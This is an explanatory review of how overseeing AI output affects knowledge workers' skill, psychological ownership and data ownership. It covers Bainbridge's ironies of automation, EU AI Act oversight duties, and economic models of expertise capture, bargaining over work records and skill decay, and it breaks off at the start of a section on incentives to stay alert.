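# Knowledge workers who oversee AI: effects on skill, ownership and agency

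## What overseeing AI asks of a knowledge worker

Knowledge workers, such as lawyers, accountants, software developers, recruiters and doctors, use and produce information. They draft, diagnose, program, advise and decide. Many of them now start with a version produced by generative AI, which creates text, code or images on request, and judge it instead of producing their own. AI agents carry out a long series of steps on their own, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages, which leaves the worker even less to produce and more to check.

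This arrangement is usually called the "human in the loop". Employers count on the worker's expertise to catch the system's errors, and developers can use the corrections to train the next version. But a worker gets no practice at what the system does, and an employer whose system has learned enough from its experts may need fewer of them. How much of this happens, and how fast, is an empirical question that economists, doctors and computer scientists have all worked on. They often use one word for several different things, so it helps to define the terms first.

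### Oversight, skill and the loss of skill

Oversight means monitoring, checking, correcting, approving or overriding what an AI system does, a definition close to the one in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). Verification is the part of oversight that establishes whether an output is right. Someone who approves an agent's plan without reading it has formally overseen the agent without verifying anything. One cause of this is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when it is wrong.

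Much of the knowledge workers use to verify AI output is tacit knowledge, which they cannot fully put into words. An experienced lawyer may sense that a clause is wrong before working out why. Codification turns know-how into records, instructions or training data that other people or machines can use. Examples include a checklist for junior colleagues and a stored history of a lawyer's edits.

When a worker uses AI, the result reflects both the AI's ability and the worker's. Unaided performance, or how well the person does the task without AI, is a cleaner measure of the worker's skill. Skill retention is keeping an ability one already has, and skill acquisition is gaining a new one. Deskilling is the loss of an existing ability, usually through lack of practice. Never-skilling is the failure to gain an ability because AI did the work that would have taught it.

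Quinn (2026), in *AI In Dental Education*, takes both terms from writing on medical education, along with a third, mis-skilling, which means learning faulty reasoning from the AI's mistakes. Quinn argues that a dental student who lets AI produce every diagnosis and treatment plan can look fluent and still lack the knowledge to treat a patient alone. Quinn concedes that the argument is theoretical and rests on research about how people learn and on early signs from outside the clinic. The first two terms can both apply to the same person. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that a clinician with long general experience can still meet a condition for which she has no mental pattern. Likewise, a senior lawyer can lose her skill with sales contracts and never learn to write a data-protection clause.

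"Deskilling" also has an older meaning, which Crowston and Bolici use in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*. In this sense, the work left for people requires less skill than the original job did. One of their examples is a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of 5,179 customer support agents, in which a chatbot raised the output of novice and low-skilled agents by 34% and did little for experienced ones. Crowston and Bolici count this as deskilling because an agent now needs less skill to do well, even if no agent in the study lost any ability. A job can require less skill as soon as the software arrives, but people lose abilities more slowly. Crowston and Bolici also cite a case of this slower loss, in which accountants at a company with highly automated software became unable to carry out one accounting process without it, and disruption followed when the company moved to a less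 automated package.

### A lawyer corrects a contract

In an invented but ordinary case, a lawyer asks an AI tool to draft a contract for a client who is buying a software service. The draft is thirty pages long and reads well. A clause on page nineteen caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees for everything, including a leak of the client's customer records. The lawyer remembers a dispute in which such a leak cost many times the annual fee. She adds an exception for data breaches and sends the contract off.

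Her correction keeps the client from signing away a claim it might badly need. It may also become training data, because the tool can store the original clause beside her version, recording what an expert would change and how. Whether the vendor may train on that pair depends on terms her firm probably agreed to without her. Correcting the draft also replaces drafting practice. She spent perhaps an hour reviewing, where she would once have spent a day writing the document and deciding how to arrange it and which party should carry which risk.

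At the time she sees only that she has stopped an error. Any training happens later on somebody else's computers, and nothing on her screen changes. She doesn't notice the lost practice either, because leaving one contract undrafted has no measurable effect on her skill. Leaving a hundred undrafted may weaken it considerably, but she finds out only when she has to draft without the tool. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, call such effects "asymptomatic" because ordinary performance measures do not pick them up. By those measures her afternoon went well, because the contract left the office sooner and with one fewer mistake.

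A trainee in her position might not have got even that far, because the draft was missing the exception for data breaches, and a reviewer has to know what should be in a draft to notice that something is missing.

### Agency and ownership

Discussions of workers and AI use "agency" and "ownership" loosely, and at least three separate things travel under those names.

Decision agency is a worker's power to choose what is done and how. The lawyer had plenty of it because she could have thrown the draft away, but in practice she let most of the draft's choices stand and objected to one. Decision agency can also shrink without anybody taking it away. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters, counts choosing thoughtlessly which tasks to give the AI as a form of deskilling, because deciding when to delegate is itself a professional skill. Delegation is handing a task or decision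 to an AI system. It becomes surrender when the worker can no longer judge the result or take the task back. The lawyer has only delegated the drafting, but the trainee will have surrendered it if he never learns to draft, even though he never had the skill to lose.

Psychological ownership is the feeling that a piece of work is one's own. Data ownership is the right to decide whether records of one's work may be used to train AI, and at what price. A person can have either without the other. The lawyer might rewrite half the contract and feel that it is entirely hers, yet have no say over what happens to her edits. She might also have a veto over every use of her edits and still not feel that a document she skimmed is hers.

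Of the three, data ownership affects pay most directly, because a worker who can refuse to let her corrections train a system can ask for something in return. Workers without that right can sometimes turn to a cruder option, knowledge withholding, where they deliberately don't document or share their expertise so that nobody can capture it. The lawyer, for example, could copy the clause into an ordinary word processor and fix it there.

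### The ironies of automation

Much of the case for worrying about the knowledge worker's skill was in print by 1983. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses operators in process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. The paper reports no experiment of its own and argues from other people's studies of operators.

The argument begins with a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, whether or not people are good at them. These amount to watching the automatic system and filling the fallback role, which means doing the work when the system fails or is unavailable.

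The fallback role requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new level of output with few actions, while a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may perform like a novice. This matters more because operators take over when something is wrong, and the job then requires more skill than usual.

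Knowledge also fades without use. People retrieve quickly what they use often, and an operator's understanding of a plant develops only through using it and seeing what works. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the day relied on skills their operators had built up under manual control, which the next generation could not be expected to have. This concern anticipated what came to be called "never-skilling" decades later.

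Even an operator who keeps all her skills while overseeing an automated plant lacks awareness of its current state. An operator in manual control keeps track of what the plant is doing and what it will do next, and this understanding takes time to build. Some operators came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over to get the feel of the process. An operator responding to an alarm has to act without this understanding.

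According to Bainbridge, monitoring an automated system is close to impossible for a person. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms are therefore needed, but someone still has to notice when an alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Even an attentive operator cannot check the computer's decisions as fast as it makes them. She can only judge whether they look acceptable, although the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than she does.

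Bainbridge recommended that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or, if that isn't possible, practice on a simulator. The most successful automated systems rarely need anyone to step in, so they may need the greatest investment in training, which Bainbridge calls perhaps the final irony. Neither simulators nor written procedures can cover faults that nobody has thought of, so the company needs the operator most when she has no instructions to follow.

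The argument applies less when alarms are frequent because, as Bainbridge noted, operators then get plenty of experience in the normal course of the day. Overseeing a mediocre system therefore gives workers practice. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) makes the same point with an economic model, in which greater reliability reduces both the need for human skill and the occasions for using it. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) seems to point the other way. In its model, giving fallible AI more tasks increases the range of tasks that workers must be able to verify and correct, so firms want more knowledgeable workers. The two results are compatible, because a job can require more knowledge than before while doing less to maintain it.

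### From the control room to the contract

The largest difference between overseeing a plant and reviewing a contract drafted by AI is that the plant operator has target values, such as the correct temperature, to compare readings with. Mitchell and colleagues note that generative systems produce long texts and code that often have no single correct answer to check against. The same is true of much expert work. In the radiation clinic that Ehsan and colleagues studied, five different treatment plans might all be valid for one patient. A lawyer can compare the draft's liability clause only with the one she would have written herself, and she knows how she would write it from years of writing such clauses.

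*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) makes a useful distinction between judgement in the economists' sense, which is roughly knowing which outcomes are worth having, and competence at verifying output. Handing work to AI does not obviously weaken judgement, but competence at verifying probably fades without practice. For example, a lawyer will still know that her client must not bear the cost of a data leak, but she may get worse at spotting a clause that makes the client liable for it.

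A contract also has no alarm to alert its reviewer to a mistake. The faulty clause was grammatical and looked like every other clause on the page. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) notes that less is known about how oversight changes when people stay busy with an AI system and nothing prompts them to look harder.

The lawyer has some advantages over a plant operator. She is not under time pressure, and Bainbridge granted that people in that position can be impressive problem solvers. She also practises some of her skill by correcting drafts every week, while a plant operator might wait months for an emergency. Agents remove part of this advantage by producing plans and intermediate results faster than anyone can review them, and by repeatedly stopping to ask for permission. Mitchell and colleagues link these requests to "approval fatigue", where users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

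The remaining difference is that developers can record a knowledge worker's edits and approvals and train AI on them. This has no real counterpart in Bainbridge's paper, since an operator who steadied a plant in 1983 did not teach the controller anything by doing so. The records can include careless oversight as well as careful oversight. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible loop in which tired overseers approve work quickly, developers treat the approvals as success, and training then favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. They present this as a risk and do not report having observed it.

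Their broader claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" goes a little further than their evidence. Most of the studies they cite concern prolonged use of AI. A lawyer who stopped drafting would lose practice whether or not she spent the time saved on checking drafts. Checking may even slow the loss, but finding out would require comparing people who check the AI's work with people who simply hand the work over.

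### The overseer in European law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor its operation, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

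These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Under the earlier schedule, every rule would have applied by August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the changes.

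The lawyer's tool probably falls outside Article 14 in any case. The examples in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* guidance include software that drafts judgments for courts, but they do not mention private contracts. Even where the article applies, its list covers awareness and controls but not maintaining the ability to do the task, so it does not address an overseer who understands automation bias but has forgotten how to write a liability clause.

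### What the evidence can show

Economic models show what follows from assumptions about how skill grows and fades, but they cannot show that those assumptions hold in a real office. Experiments can isolate the effect of AI, usually over a short time and on tasks that the researchers chose. Field studies follow real work for longer, but other changes at the workplace can also affect the results. Usage records count the tasks people hand to AI without showing whether they could have done them themselves. Surveys and interviews are well suited to studying psychological ownership but provide weak evidence on skill. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), for example, infers skill erosion from participants' reported confidence, which can fall while ability stays the same. A documented case proves that something can happen, but not how often.

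## Economic models of workers whose expertise trains AI

A lawyer who corrects contracts inside an AI tool produces a better contract for her client and also a record of how she works. Cullen, Li and Li (2025) argue in *Labor as Capital* that employment arrangements neglect the value of that record, even though it may train an AI that weakens her position when she next negotiates pay. They model mathematically how workers and firms would respond to different rules about who owns the records.

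Their September 2025 draft, marked preliminary and incomplete, presents the model and its proofs. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, a newer draft dated 30 March 2026 reports a new survey experiment and reaches the same policy conclusions.

### A firm that bargains twice

The model has one firm, several workers and two periods, representing the present and the future. In each period, the firm bargains with each worker over her wage, and she then decides how much of her knowledge to contribute. The firm records what she contributes in the first period and can use it to train an AI for the second.

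The firm can't write a contract that demands particular knowledge, because it doesn't know what its experts know until it has watched them work. Neither side can commit in the first period to a wage in the second. When they bargain again, the firm has records of the experts' work, which improve its outside option, meaning what it can fall back on if the talks fail. If an expert leaves, the job would produce nothing without AI, but with AI it produces whatever the AI can produce alone or an unskilled worker can produce with its help.

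A worker's wage is a fixed share γ of what the firm gains by reaching agreement with her, where γ is her bargaining strength, between 0 and 1. Let θ be what she produces when she holds nothing back and α what the AI produces in the same job. If the firm owns the records, her second-period wage is γ(θ − α), which falls to zero when the AI produces as much as she does.

Suppose that three equally skilled lawyers each produce 100 per period and split gains evenly with the firm (γ = 1/2). They all know the same things, and any one lawyer's records are enough to train an AI that produces 140 at every desk. Under the model's rules, these invented numbers give the following payoffs per lawyer.

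| Arrangement | Lawyer, period 1 | Lawyer, period 2 | Firm, period 1 | Firm, period 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI, or a ban on recording work | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Firm owns the records, lawyers unaware | 50 | 0 | 50 | 140 |
| Firm owns the records, lawyers hide everything at no cost | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Each lawyer owns her own records | 50 | 0 | 50 | 140 |
| Lawyers own the records collectively | 50 | 70 | 50 | 70 |

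Without AI, nothing a lawyer reveals today affects her pay tomorrow, so she has no reason to hold back.

Lawyers who don't know that their records train AI keep contributing everything. Cullen and colleagues think this is the situation in many workplaces now. Output rises in the second period and the firm keeps all of it. The AI can lower the lawyers' wages even if it produces less than they do. If it produced only 60 per desk, the firm would leave it unused and still employ all three lawyers, and output would stay at 100. But each wage would fall from 50 to 20, because the firm would lose only 40 by letting a lawyer go.

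Lawyers who do know have a reason to withhold their knowledge. They might skip documentation, move conversations off monitored channels or do less work. Hiding takes effort, so each lawyer weighs that effort against the higher wage she can expect later. If hiding takes no effort, she contributes nothing in the first period, and the firm gets neither her output nor a useful AI. Cullen and colleagues prove that the firm and every worker can then end up worse off than if the AI had never existed. A firm in that position would gain by promising not to train on its workers' records, provided the workers believed the promise.

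Free hiding is an extreme case, and the result also requires that every worker's records improve the AI. The three lawyers are interchangeable, so once one has revealed everything, the others protect nothing by hiding. The outcome in which all three reveal everything is therefore also stable, but the table's third row shows only the one in which they all hide.

A ban on recording work restores the wages in the first row but eliminates the extra 40 per desk that the AI would have produced.

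### Why selling records individually can backfire

Individual data ownership was the most popular of the three policies in Cullen and colleagues' survey of workers. It gives workers no reason to hide anything, since each worker bargains over her own records and a fuller record gives her more to sell. Its drawback is the low price she can get for them.

Suppose, leaving wages aside, that there are only two lawyers and either one's records are enough to build an AI worth 100 to the firm. When the firm bargains with the first lawyer, it expects to have the second one's records anyway. Adding hers would leave the AI's value at 100, so her marginal contribution is 0 and she has nothing to bargain with. The second lawyer is in the same position, so the firm gets the AI for nothing. If the two refuse together, the firm has no AI. Their joint agreement is therefore worth 100, and if their bargaining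 strength equals the firm's, they would get 50 to share.

A price of zero would still leave the lawyers no worse off than before if the AI had no effect on their wages, but in the full model it does. A lawyer who turns down the firm's offer loses her job and takes her records with her, but the firm still has her colleagues' records and can replace her with the AI. Each lawyer who sells makes the others easier to replace, but doesn't take this into account.

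Cullen and colleagues prove that with at least three equally skilled workers and fully interchangeable records, individual ownership of the records leaves every worker worse off than having no AI. This holds even if the workers have all the bargaining power, because there is less to bargain over. The result may not hold with two workers, because the firm then has an extra reason to hire the second worker in the first period. If it hired only the first, she would own the only set of records and could charge the firm for it. The firm may share what it saves by avoiding that charge through higher first-period wages, which can offset some or all of the workers' later losses.

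Under collective ownership, the workers bargain as one union, and if the talks fail, the firm can't use any of their records. One lawyer's contribution can't weaken another's bargaining position, so they can share their knowledge freely. Workers as a group earn more than they would without AI whenever the AI outperforms at least one of them. The firm prefers collective ownership to owning the records itself only if the workers would otherwise hide enough of their knowledge. In the table, the firm makes 120 per lawyer over the two periods with a union. When it owns the records, it makes 190 with unaware lawyers and 50 with lawyers who hide everything.

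### The Codifier's Curse

Cullen and colleagues treat the training of the AI as a single step between two rounds of bargaining. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) describe it as continuous, with experts who check AI output producing the data that later automates their own work. They call this the "Codifier's Curse" and pair it with a "Missing Junior Loop", in which automation removes the routine work that would have trained the next experts.

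In the equation, the stock of knowledge that machines can use grows through ordinary research and through "tacit extraction", written as β times T. T is the time experts spend on verification and other work that nobody can yet measure, and β, the capture rate, is how efficiently digital systems record what the experts do. A lawyer who spends ten hours a week correcting drafts in a tool that logs every edit adds a lot to the stock. She would add almost nothing if she made the same corrections with a pen, because β would be close to zero.

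An expert earns a premium for resolving the unusual cases that an AI tool gets wrong. Each answer the tool logs becomes a training example, and with enough corrections, unusual cases become routine. For example, the tool learns to draft the exception itself when a liability cap wrongly covers data leaks. As examples accumulate, automation also becomes cheaper, so firms automate more tasks and fewer cases are left that only the expert can settle.

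The equation covers less of this than the surrounding text does. It adds the same amount for every hour of checking, whether the expert is solving a new problem or approving a routine draft she hasn't read. It also leaves out how quickly new problems arrive. A new privacy law could fill a lawyer's week with clauses that no tool has processed before, while someone who checks the same form for ten years gets no such new problems. The curse should therefore be strongest in stable work.

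If all experts refused to sell their corrections to AI firms, their skills would stay scarce. Catalini and colleagues call the obstacle to such a refusal the "Experts' Dilemma" and compare it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone ends up worse off when each person does what is best for herself. Firms pay well for corrections now, and an expert who expects somebody else to sell gains nothing by refusing, because she loses the fee and the AI learns the skill anyway. The comparison is slightly inexact, because in a true prisoner's dilemma she would sell even if she were certain that everyone else would refuse. A real expert in that position might do better to refuse unless the fee was very high. But with thousands of possible sellers around the world, she can hardly ever be certain.

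These experts face the same problem as the two lawyers, but they have no common employer and therefore no obvious union. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* proposes intermediary organisations that would bargain on behalf of groups of information producers. Catalini and colleagues consider the automation of the expert class inevitable, but their argument does not support so strong a claim. The argument assumes that the experience a buyer needs is rarely unique to one person, and how often it is unique will vary greatly between occupations.

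### Do workers know the same things?

Cullen and colleagues assume that workers' records are substitutes, meaning that one worker's records add less when the firm already has another's. They don't measure how close the substitution is, though the case against individual ownership depends heavily on it. If each of the three lawyers knew a separate third of what the AI needed, losing one lawyer's records would cut the AI's output to about 93 per desk, less than a lawyer produces. By the model's formula, each lawyer would then earn about 63 in the second period under individual ownership, far more than the zero they get with identical records and not far below the 70 they get with a union.

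If the AI needed both of two lawyers' records to work at all, the lawyers would get more, not less, by bargaining separately than through a union, because each could threaten to take away the entire 100. The model's assumptions rule this case out.

Customer support probably comes close to the model, since many agents answer the same questions. In the large customer support study described earlier, the assistant learned from successful workers' conversations and spread their habits to the rest. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as the clearest demonstration of individual know-how becoming an organisation's resource. By contrast, a lawyer's memory of how one client lost a particular dispute is much harder to find in a colleague's records.

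### Does AI still need the firm's own experts?

In the model, an AI trained on no worker's records produces nothing. Cullen and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that even a very capable AI would need workplace-specific examples, and that getting them from people who already have the knowledge is likely to be more efficient than having the AI learn alone. The sources they cite for this date from 2021 and 2023, before the current generation of AI agents.

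The assumption matters for every policy. Suppose the three lawyers' firm could buy a tool that already produced 80 per desk without their records, and that their records would raise this to 140. A ban on recording would leave each lawyer with a second-period wage of 10, because the firm could use the purchased tool instead. Bargaining as a union would raise the wage to 30, still below the 50 they earned before AI. Collective ownership lets workers charge for what only they can supply, which may no longer include general skill at drafting contracts.

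Firm-specific knowledge is probably still needed, though it need not enter an AI through training. Ekelhart and colleagues point out that prompts, stored examples, logs and an assistant's memory keep a worker's judgement available to the organisation even if nobody trains a model on them. Better general models may therefore need fewer examples of how to do a job but still depend on records of how a particular firm does it.

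This assumption is in some tension with the previous one. The more specific the knowledge, the fewer people hold it and the less interchangeable their records are. Both assumptions hold only where many colleagues share knowledge that outsiders lack, such as how one company handles refunds.

### Can workers really withhold?

Workers believe they have substantial control over how much of their knowledge their employers can see, according to a summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study of workplace surveillance, describes many tactics that workers use to get around it. But in an OECD survey that Cullen and colleagues cite, about 75% of US firms said they collected data on workers through surveillance tools, and 90% of those said workers could not opt out. Ekelhart and colleagues add that workers who withhold their knowledge may have to give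 up the AI assistant their team uses to organise its work. A lawyer could avoid the assistant once by fixing a clause in an ordinary word processor, but probably could not keep doing so for a year.

The model also ties withholding to output more tightly than real work does. It assumes that a worker's contribution to the records equals her output, so she can't withhold the first without reducing the second. But the lawyer's client gets the same contract whichever program she uses to fix it. If workers can hide their methods and still do the job well, withholding makes the AI worse but does little immediate harm. The result that the firm and all its workers lose would then mostly disappear, because it depends on first-period output collapsing.

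### What an ideal union leaves out

The model treats the union's payoff as the sum of its members' payoffs, so it leaves out internal disputes. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the records of high-skilled and low-skilled workers can differ greatly in value, which could cause friction. Suppose a senior lawyer's records produce an AI worth 100, a junior's produce one worth 40, and both sets together produce one worth 100. The senior's records add 60 to the junior's 40, and if she bargains alone she can claim half of that, or 30. A union would win 50 for the pair, but an equal split would give her only 25, so she would do better to leave. The union could keep her by offering 35, but it would have to know what her records were worth and persuade the junior to accept 15.

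Once a model is trained, it may be impossible to find out how much one worker contributed to it. Ekelhart and colleagues explain that the contribution remains only as a change spread across the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Methods for estimating one person's influence are approximate. Removing that influence is harder still, since retraining from scratch is expensive and cheaper methods can damage the model's other abilities. This affects individual ownership as well, because both policies assume that the firm loses the use of the records if talks fail. A worker who refuses after the firm has trained its model may be withdrawing only the original files. Likewise, a rule that deletes logs after ninety days may remove only the files if the firm has already trained on them.

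Workers would also need a legal claim to records they usually create with the firm's equipment and intellectual property, and a union to assert that claim. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists AI terms that unions have won for writers, actors and journalists, but describes European coverage as uneven. *A Framework for Exploring the Consequences of AI-Mediated Enterprise Knowledge Access* (2023) suggests that employees who can ask an AI system for information will contact their colleagues less, which could weaken their sense of community and participation in collective bargaining.

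### When automation raises the value of expertise

In the model of Cullen and colleagues, the worker and the AI compete to do an entire job. Real jobs, however, consist of many tasks, and Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that automating some of them can make the expertise left in the job more valuable.

How automation affects a worker's pay depends on whether it removes the easier or the harder tasks. If AI takes over the formatting, cross-references and standard terms of a contract, the lawyer is left with the liability clause and the negotiation. Fewer people can do a job made up only of that work, and those who can may be able to charge more. If AI instead becomes good at liability clauses and leaves her to collect signatures, many more people can do the job and her pay is likely to fall.

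Autor and Thompson expect a mix of outcomes. AI might reduce the value of many people's expertise while amplifying that of a few, and might also let more people with suitable training and tools enter occupations such as law and health care. Wider entry would be good for the entrants but less good for those whose pay depended on keeping the occupation exclusive. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) distinguish five kinds of technological change in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, including "expertise-leveling", and regard only the creation of new tasks as unambiguously good for workers. Their policy proposals include intellectual property protection for workers' expertise.

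The contrary case and the Codifier's Curse can both apply to the same lawyer at different times. She earns more when the tool takes over the routine clauses, because she then spends her whole day on the difficult ones. But if the tool logs her work, it also collects more examples of the clauses it can't yet write. Her higher pay lasts only as long as new difficulties arise faster than the tool learns to handle the old ones.

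## Economic models of skill when AI does the work

In the bargaining models above, AI changes what a lawyer's skill is worth while the skill itself stays the same. The Missing Junior Loop, which Catalini and colleagues pair with the Codifier's Curse, concerns the skill. They treat expertise as a stock that people build up by learning and lose by forgetting:

change in S = k × E^g × P^(1−g) − d × S

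S is the stock of expertise, E is time spent on education and P is time spent on practice. The constant k sets how quickly education and practice produce expertise, d is the rate at which expertise fades, and g, between 0 and 1, is the weight of education relative to practice. Because the equation multiplies education by practice, a trainee who never practices gains no expertise, however many lectures she attends.

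Expertise stabilises when learning offsets fading, at S = (k/d) × E^g × P^(1−g). Suppose that practice has an exponent of 0.7, education stays fixed, nobody practises on simulations and AI does three-quarters of the routine work. Practice then falls to a quarter of its old level, and long-run expertise falls to 0.25^0.7, or about 38%. In a simpler version that Catalini and colleagues also use, expertise is proportional to practice and would fall to 25%. The loss is gradual in both versions. If expertise fades at 10% a year, half the loss takes about seven years. In the first version, a profession that automated its junior work today would still have more than two-thirds of its expertise at that point.

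Catalini and colleagues make the cost of verifying an output inversely proportional to expertise. If expertise falls to 38% of its old level, the same check costs about 2.6 times as much, and firms leave more output unchecked. Simulated practice can make up for lost practice on real work, but only in proportion to its realism. A trainee who loses thirty hours of drafting a week would need sixty hours of exercises that are half as instructive. Catalini and colleagues also accept that simulation can't take anyone past the current frontier of knowledge, because a task that can be simulated perfectly can also be automated.

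The learning half of the equation leaves out the time people spend verifying AI output, so in the model a lawyer who corrects drafts for ten hours a week improves the tool without gaining any skill herself. Catalini and colleagues cite falling demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. This decline fits their account, but it can't show that trainees learn nothing from checking drafts.

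### Keeping a worker ready to step in

Employers partly decide how much practice workers get. In Singh, Ghosh and Dai's *Managing the Human Fallback*, the firm chooses a level of "engagement" between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the work passes through the worker instead of going to the AI alone. The AI's capability is how good its output is when it works, and its reliability is how often it works. Worker skill and AI capability are both measured as the fraction of a standard workload completed correctly. The model focuses on workers who are less capable than the AI, so engaging them lowers current output and any benefit can only come later.

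In each period, a worker's skill moves by a fraction of the gap between her skill and the AI's capability. For example, a worker might have a skill of 0.5 and the AI a capability of 0.9. If engagement closes 20% of the gap, her skill rises to 0.58. If the firm leaves the work to the AI and the gap widens by 20%, her skill falls to 0.42. The difference of 0.16 matters to the firm only when the AI fails, so at a failure rate of 10% it is worth 0.016 of a workload per period.

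The firm has to weigh this against the output it gives up. In one of the paper's illustrations, full engagement pulls output 5% of the way from the AI's level down to the worker's. Here the loss would be 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.018, so the firm would do slightly better to let her skill decline, even before counting the higher wage it would pay her for more skill.

Closing 20% of the gap is also generous. With the learning and forgetting rates from the same illustration and a 10% failure rate, full engagement closes less than 5% of the gap, while no engagement widens it by 27%. Workers have fewer failures to learn from when the AI is more reliable, so they must be engaged in more of the work to keep their skill constant. At those rates, a worker must be engaged in 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time, 86% if it fails 10% of the time and 98% if it fails 1% of the time. *The Institutional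 Window* (2026), which calibrates the model for particular occupations, finds that radiologists would have to read more than nine in ten cases without decisive machine input to keep their unaided ability.

That result is so bleak because it rests on the assumption that checking a correct output teaches the worker nothing. *The Institutional Window* relaxes this assumption and proves that better AI still requires more engagement unless checking a correct output teaches exactly as much as diagnosing a failure. But the increase can be very small. If a correct output taught half as much as a failure, then with the rates above the worker would need 52% engagement at a 10% failure rate and 54% at a 1% failure rate, so the paradox would have almost no practical effect. For the lawyer, the outcome depends on how much she learns from reading twenty good drafts before she reaches the bad one.

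### Which workers get the practice

In the model, a firm whose workers can't leave invests most in training the least skilled. Closing 20% of the skill gap adds 0.08 for a worker at 0.5 but only 0.02 for a worker at 0.8. Wages also rise faster at higher skill levels, so extra skill costs the firm less when the worker is less skilled. The firm wants an adequate stand-in at the lowest cost and has no reason to train a worker beyond that.

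Worker mobility between firms can reverse the order of investment. *Managing the Human Fallback* models two identical firms that pay the same market wage, so they compete for workers through the skill their jobs build. That skill is worth most to workers who are already well up the wage curve. A firm also loses little output by engaging these workers, because their output is close to the AI's. Investment can therefore shift towards the most skilled of the workers who are still below the AI's level, which would be bad for juniors even in a firm that takes training seriously.

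The shift happens only if workers care a good deal about what a job will teach them. If they respond weakly, mobility reduces firms' investment in training, because a rival may hire the people a firm has trained.

Some of this follows from the gap rule, which is more a convenient assumption than an observed law. The rule treats the AI's skill as the upper limit on what workers can learn, so a more capable AI gives engaged workers more to learn and erodes the skill of disengaged ones faster. Under this rule, a worker who is already as good as the AI never loses skill, whether or not she practises. That is hard to reconcile with Bainbridge's experienced operators, who lost skill when they only watched.

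### The augmentation trap

A firm may neglect skill even when keeping it would be worthwhile, because the manager who decides how much AI to use may have moved on before the loss appears. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a worker who uses AI at an intensity u between 0 and 1. Her skill S drifts towards (1 − u) times her potential, so an analyst who spends half her time using AI ends up at half her potential. Her output is

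(1 − u)S + (a + bS − cu)u

The first part is her own work. In the second part, *a* is what the AI contributes regardless of who uses it, *b* is how much its contribution depends on the user's skill, and *c* reflects people's tendency to hand over the easiest tasks first. Drafting reports from a template has a high *a* and a low *b*, while client strategy has a low *a* and a high *b*.

Adopting AI raises output at once, and skill declines afterwards. A decision-maker who foresees this may still accept lower output in the long run in return for more now, an outcome Caosun and Aral call steady-state loss. They reserve "augmentation trap" for cases where the worker's lifetime welfare is lower than if AI had never arrived. A worker who counts all the benefits of skill can fall into the trap only if someone else sets her usage, since she could otherwise choose not to use AI.

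In one example, a manager with an expected tenure of three years chooses an AI usage of 0.26, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 0.14. The worker's skill settles at 75% of its potential under the manager's policy and 86% under her own. If usage stays at 0.26, the equations imply that output rises by about 22% at first, falls below its original level after about five years, when the manager is expected to have left, and settles about 6% below that level.

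The worker in this example narrowly avoids the trap. At her own discount rate, she ends up about 1% better off than if she had never had AI, because the large gains come early. But if her skill also has some value to her outside this job, perhaps because it lets her find another, AI leaves her worse off once that value reaches roughly a twentieth of what the skill produces at work. Caosun and Aral also credit her with all her output. If her pay followed her skill instead, she would get none of the early gains.

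In the model, a workforce can also split permanently into skilled and unskilled workers. When AI mostly replaces expertise, less skilled workers gain more from it, so they use it more and lose skill faster, which gives them more reason to use it. In one illustration, workers who start below about 1.67 on a scale where full potential is 5 end up with no skill, while those who start above it reach their full potential. This threshold rises when a manager with a shorter horizon sets the policy on AI use, so a junior who would have become an expert under her own policy can end up fully dependent on AI under the manager's. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) applies the argument to whole organisations. The wage bill falls in every version of its model, so a firm can't tell from its savings whether it is still producing successors.

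In Caosun and Aral's model, the loss of skill depends on how much a person uses AI, not on how they use it. A lawyer who critiques a draft thoroughly and one who accepts it unread lose skill at the same rate if they use the tool equally often. But Caosun and Aral also cite a coding trial in which participants who stayed mentally engaged learned more than those who delegated, which suggests that a single measure of usage is too coarse.

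### Paying people to stay alert

An overseer's skill is of little use if she doesn't check the AI's work. Bastani and Cachon (2025) described a "human-AI contracting paradox" in which motivating someone to watch an AI costs more as the AI becomes more reliable. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

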